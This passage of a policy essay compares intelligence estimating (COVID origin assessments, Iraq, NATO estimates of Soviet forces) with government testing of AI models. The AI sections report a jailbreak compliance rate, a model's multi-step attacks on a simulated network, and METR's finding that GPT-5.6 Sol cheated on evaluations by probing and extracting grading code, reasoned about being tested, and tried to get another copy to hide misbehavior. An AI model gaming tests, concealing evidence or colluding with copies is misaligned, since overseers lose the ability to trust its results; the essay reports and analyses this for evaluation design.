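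The agencies said they disagreed mostly because they weighed secret reporting, scientific papers and the gaps in both differently. Secret reporting doesn't seem to have helped much, since many of the reasons they published come from academic papers, which the WHO panel could read too.

### Names without confidence, and confidence without names

The public learned how the agencies were divided in installments.

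| Public version | Animal origin | Research-related origin | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the Council, low confidence | One unnamed agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council, no confidence given | Department of Energy and FBI, no confidence given | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | CIA (low confidence), Department of Energy and FBI | One agency, if no other moved |

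The 2021 version gave the agencies' confidence levels but not their names. The New York Times identified the agency with moderate confidence as the FBI, according to The China Project's *COVID origins*. Congress then passed a law requiring more disclosure. In response, ODNI (2023) named the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA but left out all confidence levels. It reported that the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory accident "for different reasons", without giving the reasons, and an annex remained secret. The 2002 Iraq estimate had given the President the agencies' names and their reasons.

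In January 2025 a spokesperson for the CIA, which had been undecided, told CBS News that the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and that both were still plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not come from new intelligence and that the CIA had done the work under the previous administration. An agency can reasonably change its mind about old evidence, but under the seventh standard in Directive 203 its analysts should explain the change. The spokesperson cited only the "available body of reporting". The change may also have been small, since an agency that moved from 50 to 55 percent could have made the same statement.

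The group U.S. Right To Know obtained a secret National Intelligence Council memo, dated eight days before the CIA's announcement, through a lawsuit. According to the group's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments "because of new reporting". The government blacked out the agencies' names and what they had learned, details that might have explained more.

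Germany's foreign intelligence service seems to have been much surer. In March 2025 the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that in 2020 the service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent, which is "very likely" on the scale in Directive 203. But the German government had not published the estimate, so outsiders could not tell whether the service had better evidence than the Americans or had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same evidence.

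### The joint study with China

WHO's first study of the virus's origin depended on China's consent. WHO and China agreed on its terms in July 2020, and a team of Chinese and international experts worked in Wuhan early in 2021. In March the team concluded that a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely" and that the virus might have arrived on imported frozen goods, as Fortune (2021) reported. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not think the assessment had been "extensive enough". The United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries criticized the study in a joint statement.

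IPCC authors would normally need high confidence to write "extremely unlikely" (a probability of at most 5 percent), and the joint team had little basis for such confidence. Staff of the Wuhan institute assured the team that they followed safety procedures, and the team did not carry out a physical inspection, according to WHO.

Chinese officials have nevertheless relied on those two words ever since. When the CIA announced that it had changed its view, a foreign ministry spokeswoman called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" and cited the experts' "field visits to relevant laboratories", according to Al Jazeera's *CIA says ‘more likely’ COVID-19 originated from a lab*. The experts had not inspected the laboratories they visited.

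### What the WHO panel could show

In November 2021 WHO set up a standing panel of 27 scientists from many countries, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Its members serve in a personal capacity, like those of the UN panel on AI. They met 52 times and reported in June 2025. They wrote that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but they could not tell when, where or how the virus first infected a person. They could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. They found no evidence for the frozen-goods theory, which the joint study had rated more likely than a laboratory accident, and no scientific support for the claim that someone had deliberately altered the virus.

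Readers can follow the panel's reasoning. Of the early patients whose contacts were known, about a third had links to Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market, and about 45 percent had no known link to any market. The patients without a link also tended to live near the market. Other researchers later found the virus and the DNA of susceptible wild animals in swabs from the same stalls. SAGO considered this the most compelling evidence for an animal origin. It is not proof, because infected people could have brought the virus to the market, and the authorities seem to have removed many of the animals before anyone could test them.

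SAGO also reported that its members had no raw data from any source, and it described what happened when they or WHO's staff asked for more information.

| Request | Addressed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from early patients | Chinese data center | Not released |
| Details of animals sold at Wuhan's markets, their source farms and any tests | China | Not supplied in the detail needed |
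| Staff health records, audits and safety files from Wuhan laboratories | China | Refused; China proposed investigating laboratories abroad instead |
| Data behind the American intelligence reports | United States | Access not granted |
| Data behind the German report | Germany | Reply that the report was still in preparation |

This list is probably the most useful part of the report for anyone designing a similar panel. It shows that China was not the only government that withheld evidence. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes critics of the report, one of whom said it "adds almost nothing". They were right that it contained few new facts, but a panel that can only ask for data cannot do much about that, and SAGO at least recorded who had refused.

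SAGO gave most weight to peer-reviewed papers, which probably affected its conclusion. Biologists publish papers about bat viruses and market swabs, but laboratories don't publish their sick leave records or accident files, so little evidence of an accident would be in the journals even if one had happened. SAGO found that most published evidence supported an animal origin partly because of the kind of evidence people publish. It allowed for this by declining to rule out an accident, but it did not say how likely it thought one was, and it used no scale for likelihood or confidence.

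SAGO did not reliably preserve other people's caveats either. Its members were careful scientists reading a short public document, yet in one passage they wrote that all the American agencies agreed that the virus was not genetically engineered. Most of the agencies had thought so, but only with low confidence, and two had declined to judge.

### Twenty-three names

On the day the report came out, WHO (2025) described SAGO as a panel of 27 experts and thanked all of them, but the report lists only 23 authors. According to a footnote, three members, from scientific institutes in China, Russia and Cambodia, had asked WHO not to list them as authors. A fourth, Carlos Morel, had made the same request and resigned two weeks earlier. None of them gave a reason in print. They may have thought the report too hard on China, or too soft, or they may have worried about their jobs at home. Scientists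 serving in a personal capacity can speak without their government's permission, but they still have to live and work in their own countries.

Maria Guzman, a Cuban virologist, stayed on as an author but, according to another footnote, did not agree with including an evaluation of a possible laboratory incident. This resembles the footnotes in American estimates, since readers know who objected and to what. But a dissenting agency usually thinks its colleagues have reached the wrong answer, whereas Guzman objected to her colleagues taking up the question at all.

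### What "low confidence" told the public

The agencies wrote in 2021 that they assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. Directive 203 bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, for good reason. "Most likely" means only that one explanation is ahead of the other, whether by 51 to 49 or 90 to 10. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is poor, but someone who reads that an agency has "low confidence in a lab leak" could easily think the agency considers one improbable, which is the opposite of what the CIA meant.

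Counting the agencies on each side does not help much. In 2021, five bodies leaned one way with low confidence, and one leaned the other way with moderate confidence. They had also read much of the same reporting, so the five judgments were not independent.

Journalists did explain the "low confidence" label. In its article on the CIA, Fortune wrote that it suggested evidence that was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". The Independent published nearly the same explanation, but its opening sentence called the report a "bombshell". In 2021 the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency’s ‘case’ for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis* focused its headline on the one agency that favored an accident and mentioned the five bodies that leaned the other way later in the article. Neither newspaper got its facts wrong. A low-confidence judgment is still news, and the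 confidence level seldom fits in a headline.

Others blamed the agencies for being too cautious. Shoham and Kuperwasser (2021), one of them a retired Israeli general, called the August summary "excessively inconclusive" and the October version "unduly faint". After Iraq, two inquiries had criticized the agencies for hiding how little they knew. When the agencies admitted how little they knew about the origin of COVID-19, readers questioned their usefulness, as Kent had warned they would.

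American officials dropped the caveats altogether in June 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, released nearly 400 pages of documents through an ODNI web page titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. She accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. Fauci has denied misleading lawmakers. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described the institute's research as "now widely viewed" as the source of a laboratory leak. Yet the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion, according to Çebi Demir's *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026). ODNI did not break its own Directive 203, which covers the work of analysts but not press releases.

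The documents support a more modest story. In a May 2020 report, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory judged that the Wuhan institute had everything needed for the accidental release of a modified virus. They concluded only that such a release deserved "equal weight" with a natural origin and with the accidental release of a natural virus, according to U.S. Right To Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. If equal weight meant equal probability, the chance of a laboratory accident would be two in three, because two of the three scenarios involve a laboratory. But if the analysts had counted farms and markets as separate scenarios, and laboratory accidents as one, the same method would have given one in three. Public readers need to know that the result depends on how analysts divide up the possibilities as much as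 they need to know the number.

James Erdman, a CIA officer who had served on a task force Gabbard created, had made a more serious charge in May. He testified that between 2021 and 2023 CIA analysts repeatedly concluded that a laboratory accident was likely, and that managers altered or buried their findings. He acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up, and a CIA spokesperson called the hearing "dishonest political theater". If he is right, the published list of agencies misrepresented what the CIA's experts thought. Outsiders can't check his claim because the drafts are secret, whereas a SAGO member who thought the chairs had distorted the evidence could have shown readers the papers.

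### A fact that perhaps nobody knows

Unlike the question of whether Stalin would invade Yugoslavia, the question of how the pandemic began has a fixed answer, because the first infection has already happened. But the answer may not be a secret, because it is possible that nobody knows it. The agencies judged that if there was an accident, Chinese officials probably did not know about it in the first months. A researcher might have had a mild infection and never suspected it. If the source was an animal, it may have been sold and eaten before anyone thought to test it. If nobody recorded what happened, spies have no record to steal, and scientists may be unable to reconstruct it.

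China's refusals are therefore weaker evidence of guilt than they seem. The agencies thought China was obstructing investigators partly because its own government did not know what an investigation would find. China was also slow to release evidence that pointed away from the laboratory. Chinese scientists collected the market samples in January 2020, but SAGO learned about the additional genetic data from those samples only in 2023, after foreign researchers had analyzed the data. Those data are now the best evidence for an animal origin. A government that was hiding an accident and understood what the samples contained would have had good reason to publish the data early. Iraq's concealment had misled analysts in a similar way.

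When part of the answer might be secret, a public panel has to separate what the open evidence favors from what it cannot assess because someone is withholding the evidence. SAGO did this, and a panel on AI that depends on what developers disclose could also list what it cannot assess. The American agencies published two things that SAGO could use. They named the discoveries that would allow a firmer answer, either the specific route from an animal to a person or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a very close relative before the outbreak, and they listed the questions they wanted China to answer. None of this exposed a source, and readers learned more from it than from the confidence levels.

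The January 2025 memo also contained a plan to combine the two approaches. According to U.S. Right To Know, the agencies intended to set up a panel of outside experts to study the origins independently. The memo does not name the panel's members, and there is no sign that it ever met. If its members had been allowed to read the secret reporting, they could have told the public whether it supported either explanation without revealing how the agencies got it. SAGO had asked for the same data and received none. Other governments would still have had to trust a panel chosen by one government with a stake in the answer.

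## Government tests of AI models: hidden facts and unsettled science

Anyone who has a copy of an AI model can run it again, whereas nobody can repeat the first weeks of the pandemic. Governments have begun to run models in tests called evaluations. They give a model a set of tasks, count how many it completes, and compare the result with those of other models.

Evaluations complicate the distinction between secrets and mysteries. Developers keep secrets, such as which models they have trained but not released, what material they trained them on, and what has gone wrong inside their systems. The capabilities of future models are a mystery. But many questions fit neither description. For example, a new model may already be able to break into a poorly defended network, but its developer may not know this until someone tests it. An evaluation can provide the answer without anyone stealing or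 disclosing anything.

### A Chinese model on American servers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. In his AI Action Plan, President Donald Trump directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, a task close to an intelligence assignment. In September 2025 CAISI published results comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

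The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". American intelligence analysts try to keep policymakers' conclusions out of their findings. Lutnick's conclusion appeared in the announcement's second paragraph, which gave readers a reason to wonder whether the testers had set out to reach it.

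Their later methods answer some of that doubt. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, on servers that CAISI controlled. CAISI (2026) had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a test of graduate-level science questions, so a faulty setup probably did not hold the model back. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen their questions in training.

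| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 performed level with American models about two months old, while on those CAISI chose, it performed level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

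CAISI got its figure by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. In its formula, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If the formula is right, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

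Each score's margin of 28 points doesn't cover the choice of what to test. CAISI gives five fields equal weight, so a single set of abstract puzzles counts as much as three mathematics competitions on which the two models nearly tie. Different weights would give a different number of months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* collects several estimates from the autumn of 2026: three to six months from Mozilla, six to seven from the research organization Epoch AI for one pair of models, and up to nine after new restrictions on chips and on copying from American models. A minister who saw only one of these estimates would not know that they measure somewhat different things.

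CAISI also found that V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek cost more. Publishing a result that its minister probably did not want makes CAISI's later findings easier to believe.

CAISI's reports are also getting closer to the American standards for intelligence analysis. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese model, presents CAISI's overall judgment, its test results and the developer's claims separately, much as the third standard in Directive 203 requires. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out. Directive 203 defines "probable" as 55 to 80 percent, but CAISI does not define the word, so a reader cannot tell whether it was following the directive.

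In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models were unnamed, so outsiders could repeat only half of the comparison.

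None of these tests can show what a Chinese company has built but not released. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this worries people in Washington. They still ask whether China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. Qian thinks the anxiety is mostly psychological, since nobody she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. That is a fair criticism, and the Iraq analysts had shown how a fear of hidden programs can persist despite contrary evidence. But the question is still sensible, because CAISI's eight-month figure compares publicly released models. Companies in both countries may have better ones, which spies could learn about even though testers cannot examine them.

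### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that the American developer Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. Other researchers cannot download the model and repeat the tests, so claims about it are harder to check than claims about a rival country's open model, even though it comes from a friendly country.

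AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them.

These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack needs many in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

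The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a sample so small that, by the usual calculation, its true success rate on this network could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI cautiously concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. An official learns more from this than from "moderate confidence", because AISI specified what evidence is missing and how someone could get it.

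Mythos Preview also failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents the kind of industrial system that runs machinery. AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way. A newer version that AISI tested in May finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but the first successes on "Cooling Tower" are harder to explain that way. A government that had read the April result as a limit would have been wrong by the middle of May.

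Testing a model's abilities, even on a simulated network, also cannot show what people will do with it. What attackers will choose to do is as much a mystery as what Stalin would decide about Yugoslavia. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos includes an objection from skeptics that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if attackers used a model more skillfully or against weaker targets.

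### Eleven, 71 or more than 270 hours

METR, the independent testing organization that investigated the Hugging Face incident, had an even harder time with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths and estimates a "50 percent time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate does not measure how long the model can keep running.

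GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats such attempts.

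| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The first estimate is about a day and a half of working time, and the last is nearly seven weeks. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two days to more than five years, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR (2026) does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes.

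The uncertainty remained even though OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version it called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A spy inside OpenAI could not have told METR which of the three numbers was right, because that depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who needs the work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model might achieve by any means should give successful cheating more weight, although a model that steals the answer to a long task has not shown that it could do the task. No one rule for counting cheating is right for every purpose, so METR was right to publish all three numbers.

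METR still had to reach a judgment, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its own measurement could not support this, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is the one governments would care about most, and it rested partly on numbers from the model's developer and partly on an assumption that the new model would be much like its predecessors. Iraq analysts also relied on the past when they had too little new evidence, but METR at least told its readers that it was doing so.

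### What a second test can do

Before the war, American intelligence could not question Curveball directly, whereas AI testers can question a model many times under different conditions. AISI, for example, gave each attempt a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have improved them further. An attacker with more money might therefore get better results than AISI did.

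Repetition also changes what a percentage means. When Kent put the odds of an attack on Yugoslavia at 65 to 35, he was expressing a belief about something that would happen once or not at all, and nobody could show that 50 to 50 would have been a better estimate. The 73 percent for Mythos Preview comes from counting test results. If another laboratory ran the same model on the same tasks and got 40 percent, somebody would have to find the mistake. AISI's analysts are in much the same position as Kent when they move from results on simulated networks to judgments about real companies.

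Outsiders need the tasks as well as the model to repeat a test, but testers have good reason to keep some tasks secret. If CAISI published its programming benchmark, developers could train on it and the scores would lose their meaning. CAISI plans to publish a fuller description of the benchmark, which will help outsiders judge its design but won't let them rerun it.

### What developers let testers see

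Testers can repeat some tests only with the developer's cooperation. CAISI needed no permission to test the Chinese open-weight models. But its hacking tests also used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked some of the public versions' safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Only the developers could supply those versions.

METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI shows how much control a developer can have over an outside evaluator's report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the public should not regard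 its work as "robust formal oversight".

METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers can share technical details only if they know the details will not spread. Intelligence services share secrets with each other on similar terms. However, readers have to rely on METR's account of how OpenAI used its right of approval, and they might not learn about another evaluation if the company objected to its conclusion.

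Even a tester with full access to a finished model sees only part of what the company knows. METR learned about incidents inside OpenAI, some involving attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions, because OpenAI told it. The UN panel complained that governments, too, mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. DeepSeek's report on V4 shows that this choice can matter even when every published number is accurate. A government that had seen only DeepSeek's benchmarks would have underestimated the American lead by about six months. Governments could ease this part of the evidence dilemma by requiring developers to disclose more.

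### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead because the model reacts to it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI reported an incident in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

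METR found the model's open misbehavior reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behavior and was willing to report it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to hide their misbehavior. On its face, this reasoning resembles that of the Army analysts who treated Iraq's explanation of the aluminum tubes as a cover story.

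METR's reasoning is better because it names evidence that could settle the matter. It wants deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testing the finished model before release does not provide. It also wants developers not to train models to produce acceptable-looking chains of thought, because that might teach a model to leave out its intentions. With such access, finding less misbehavior could be reassuring.

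Testers can also measure how much their tests miss. They could train models to misbehave in secret, give them to colleagues without saying what is wrong, and count how often the colleagues find the fault. If the colleagues caught 9 out of 10 such models, a clean result on a new model would be good evidence that it was not secretly misbehaving, provided the planted faults resembled those that arise by accident. American analysts had no country similar to Iraq with a known weapons program on which to test their satellites.

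A model that behaves differently under observation resembles an adversary. It may conceal what it can do, and a tester who trusts its good behavior can be deceived, as inspectors were in Iraq before 1991. But the tester can copy the model, change one word of its instructions to see what happens, and restart it with no memory of the last test, which inspectors could not do with Iraq's officials. METR points out that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so clearer instructions may remove some of the cheating.

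The comparison also fails in a less comforting way. When a government hides a plan, a good enough source could reveal it. But a model that cheats in one test may have no plan for the next situation, and its behavior there may depend on details that nobody has thought to try. Reading its chain of thought may then not help, just as a source in Moscow could not reveal an invasion the government had not yet considered. Testing more situations and monitoring the model after release would be more useful than treating every odd result as deception and looking for a hidden intention.

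### An intelligence chief for "super intelligence"

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in managing it is due within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027.

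Clayton has been a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he has no background in the technology industry, although Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says he helped set up a cybersecurity practice at his law firm. He was sworn in as intelligence chief only in August.

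The appointment combines two jobs that the United States has tried to keep separate. Clayton oversees the agencies that would judge how far China's AI has come, and his office issued Directive 203, which requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. He now also leads a policy effort that depends on China staying behind. In September he told CNBC that no American should think a pause in AI development was "a good strategy", and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". An analyst who concluded that the American lead was large enough to allow a pause would be contradicting the head of the intelligence community. That could deter the analyst even without an order to write something else. The Department of Energy's analysts were reluctant to contradict the case against Iraq, though no one had pressured them.

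The appointment also has an advantage. Clayton can ask for secret reporting on unreleased Chinese models, which CAISI cannot test, and have it compared with CAISI's test results. A task force without access to intelligence would have to guess about those models. But the task force's report will probably not count as an intelligence product under Directive 203, so unless Clayton chooses to apply the directive, the task force would not have to explain its sources, rate its confidence or record who disagreed.

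Other departments have since adopted the new term. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5 to coordinate prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but left its programs unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

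The names follow an executive order of September 29, in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that he also ordered a proposal for a federal definition. For now, Marine Corps guidance uses the new term for everything the legal definition of AI already covered. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people. A foreign official reading an American report on the risks of super intelligence could therefore mistake a sentence about ordinary software for a warning about something much more powerful. That would be a worse misunderstanding than the one over "likely" in climate reports and intelligence estimates.

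What the government can learn about the companies still depends mostly on what they agree to show. Under the voluntary accord they signed with Trump at the end of September, developers promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee them. Company representatives and officials met again in early December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, the companies committed to setting up internal teams and hiring auditors by the end of the year, and they want the committee to meet by January 31, 2027. Clayton's report is due about a day later, before the committee will have had time to find out much.

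## NATO: intelligence agreed among allies

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance that now has 32 members in Europe and North America, has written intelligence texts for many governments since the 1950s, whereas Clayton's task force will write for one president. Like a National Intelligence Estimate, NATO's texts are based on secret evidence, but their authors come from different countries and have to agree with one another, like the members of the UN panel on AI.

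### Three countries write for the rest

In a confidential study, NATO (1951) set out what the Soviet bloc's forces could do if they attacked. The alliance later began producing a regular estimate of Soviet strength, which officials knew by its document number, 161. Until 1966 the United States, Britain and France approved the estimate for all members as the Standing Group, a committee in Washington that guided NATO's military planning. The other members planned their defenses around it.

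The terms of reference told each country which chapters to draft. According to the CIA's *US Position Paper for SG 161/19* (1964), the Americans were assigned the chapters on ground forces and on science and technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US armed forces, wrote the first draft, and a working group from the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces revised it. Sherman Kent's Board of National Estimates was then supposed to coordinate it among the agencies as it would a national estimate, and the agency chiefs had to accept it. But the working group could not meet until December 29 and the chiefs had to act on January 6, so Kent's board did its coordinating in the working group's meeting.

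All this work produced only the American position. The three countries' delegations then met in a working group, with subcommittees on subjects such as politics and economics, to agree on a common text. The Americans had the advantage of meeting at home. For the edition covering 1960 to 1965, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *U. S. Delegation to the Ad Hoc Intelligence Working Group* (1961) limited American agencies to one delegate and one alternate per subcommittee, because the French and British delegations would be small. The head of the American delegation also chaired the steering committee.

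Disagreements among a country's intelligence agencies could be lost before an estimate reached allied ministers. In January 1959 the head of US Air Force intelligence disagreed with one paragraph of the American paper and planned to send his views separately, according to the CIA's *US Position Paper for Standing Group Intelligence Estimate for NATO Planning* (1959). The United States would normally have presented a single position to its allies, so a dissent that the President could have read in a national estimate might never have reached a minister in Oslo or Rome.

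In 1966 France left NATO's integrated military command and the Standing Group dissolved. The next estimate, MC 161/67, needed approval from all 13 nations on the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body. From March 25 to April 5, 1974, the members held a conference in Brussels to review the estimate and a paper on the Soviet bloc's military presence in the Middle East and North Africa, according to the Wilson Center's *NATO Conference on intelligence (AHIWG)* (1974).

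### Agreement on the count, disagreement on the attack

According to the CIA's *NATO Ministerial Meeting December 1966 Warsaw Pact Military Threat* (1966), a briefing prepared for a meeting of NATO ministers, the NATO allies had "essential agreement" on how many forces the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact partners had. They disagreed about how those forces would attack.

American, British and West German experts had worked through five imagined attacks on central Europe, from a surprise nuclear strike to a small grab for territory. For a planned attack without mobilization, the British and Germans counted 20 well-manned divisions stationed in the Soviet Union as reinforcements. The Americans qualified that count because the divisions were far away, belonged to scattered armies and lacked support units. For an attack after mobilization, the countries disagreed mainly about how long the buildup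 would take, which the Americans estimated at three to four weeks. The length of the buildup mattered because NATO would have the same time to bring in its own reinforcements.

Satellites and spies could uncover the number of divisions, but how a war would begin was harder to establish because Moscow may not have known either. The experts therefore listed the national positions separately, with a number for each. This let a minister see who disagreed and by how much, which is more than a footnote usually shows. But few ministers saw this comparison, and the officials noted that it was less widely known and accepted in the alliance than the established estimate.

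The agreed count was also useful for other work. In the early 1970s NATO was preparing to negotiate with the Warsaw Pact about reducing forces in central Europe. When members of its data group disagreed over certain figures, they used data they had all already accepted, according to NATO (1973). In 1977 the group proposed using the estimate's definition of a combat aircraft. Its members could not agree whether to list armored troop carriers, and NATO (1977) suggested putting those numbers in a footnote. Allies who disagreed about when a war might start could still use the same figures if they had agreed on what to count.

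### Whether the count was right

In the 1950s NATO credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions. Alexandre Parodi, France's representative, found it hard to see how a country that had suffered so much destruction and only recently revived its industry could sustain such an effort. The National Security Archive has notes on the discussion, in which someone also asked whether a Soviet division was comparable to a Western one.

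In 1982 the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that only about a third of the Soviet Union's postwar divisions had been at full strength. American analysts had already moved in the same direction by December 1966, when they counted 141 Soviet line divisions but only 109 with at least 60 percent of their soldiers. The other 32 existed but had fewer soldiers, so a general who planned for 141 complete divisions would have been preparing for a much larger army than the one he faced.

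Early American estimates of Soviet capabilities also relied on worst cases, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. Analysts usually placed the worst case a year and a half to two years ahead, and the date moved later as the years passed. They did not estimate how likely a war was. Historians still disagree about how misleading the early estimates were. Phillip Karber and Jerald Combs defended them against critics like Evangelista, and *Commentary on Phillip A. Karber and Jerald A. Combs* (Duffield, 1998) replied in the same journal.

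Agreement among a dozen allied governments on the same number mostly showed that they trusted Washington. It added little to the evidence, because most of the intelligence came from the United States. In 1966, the intelligence behind the NATO estimate was "almost identical" to that behind the American one.

### Why allies hold back

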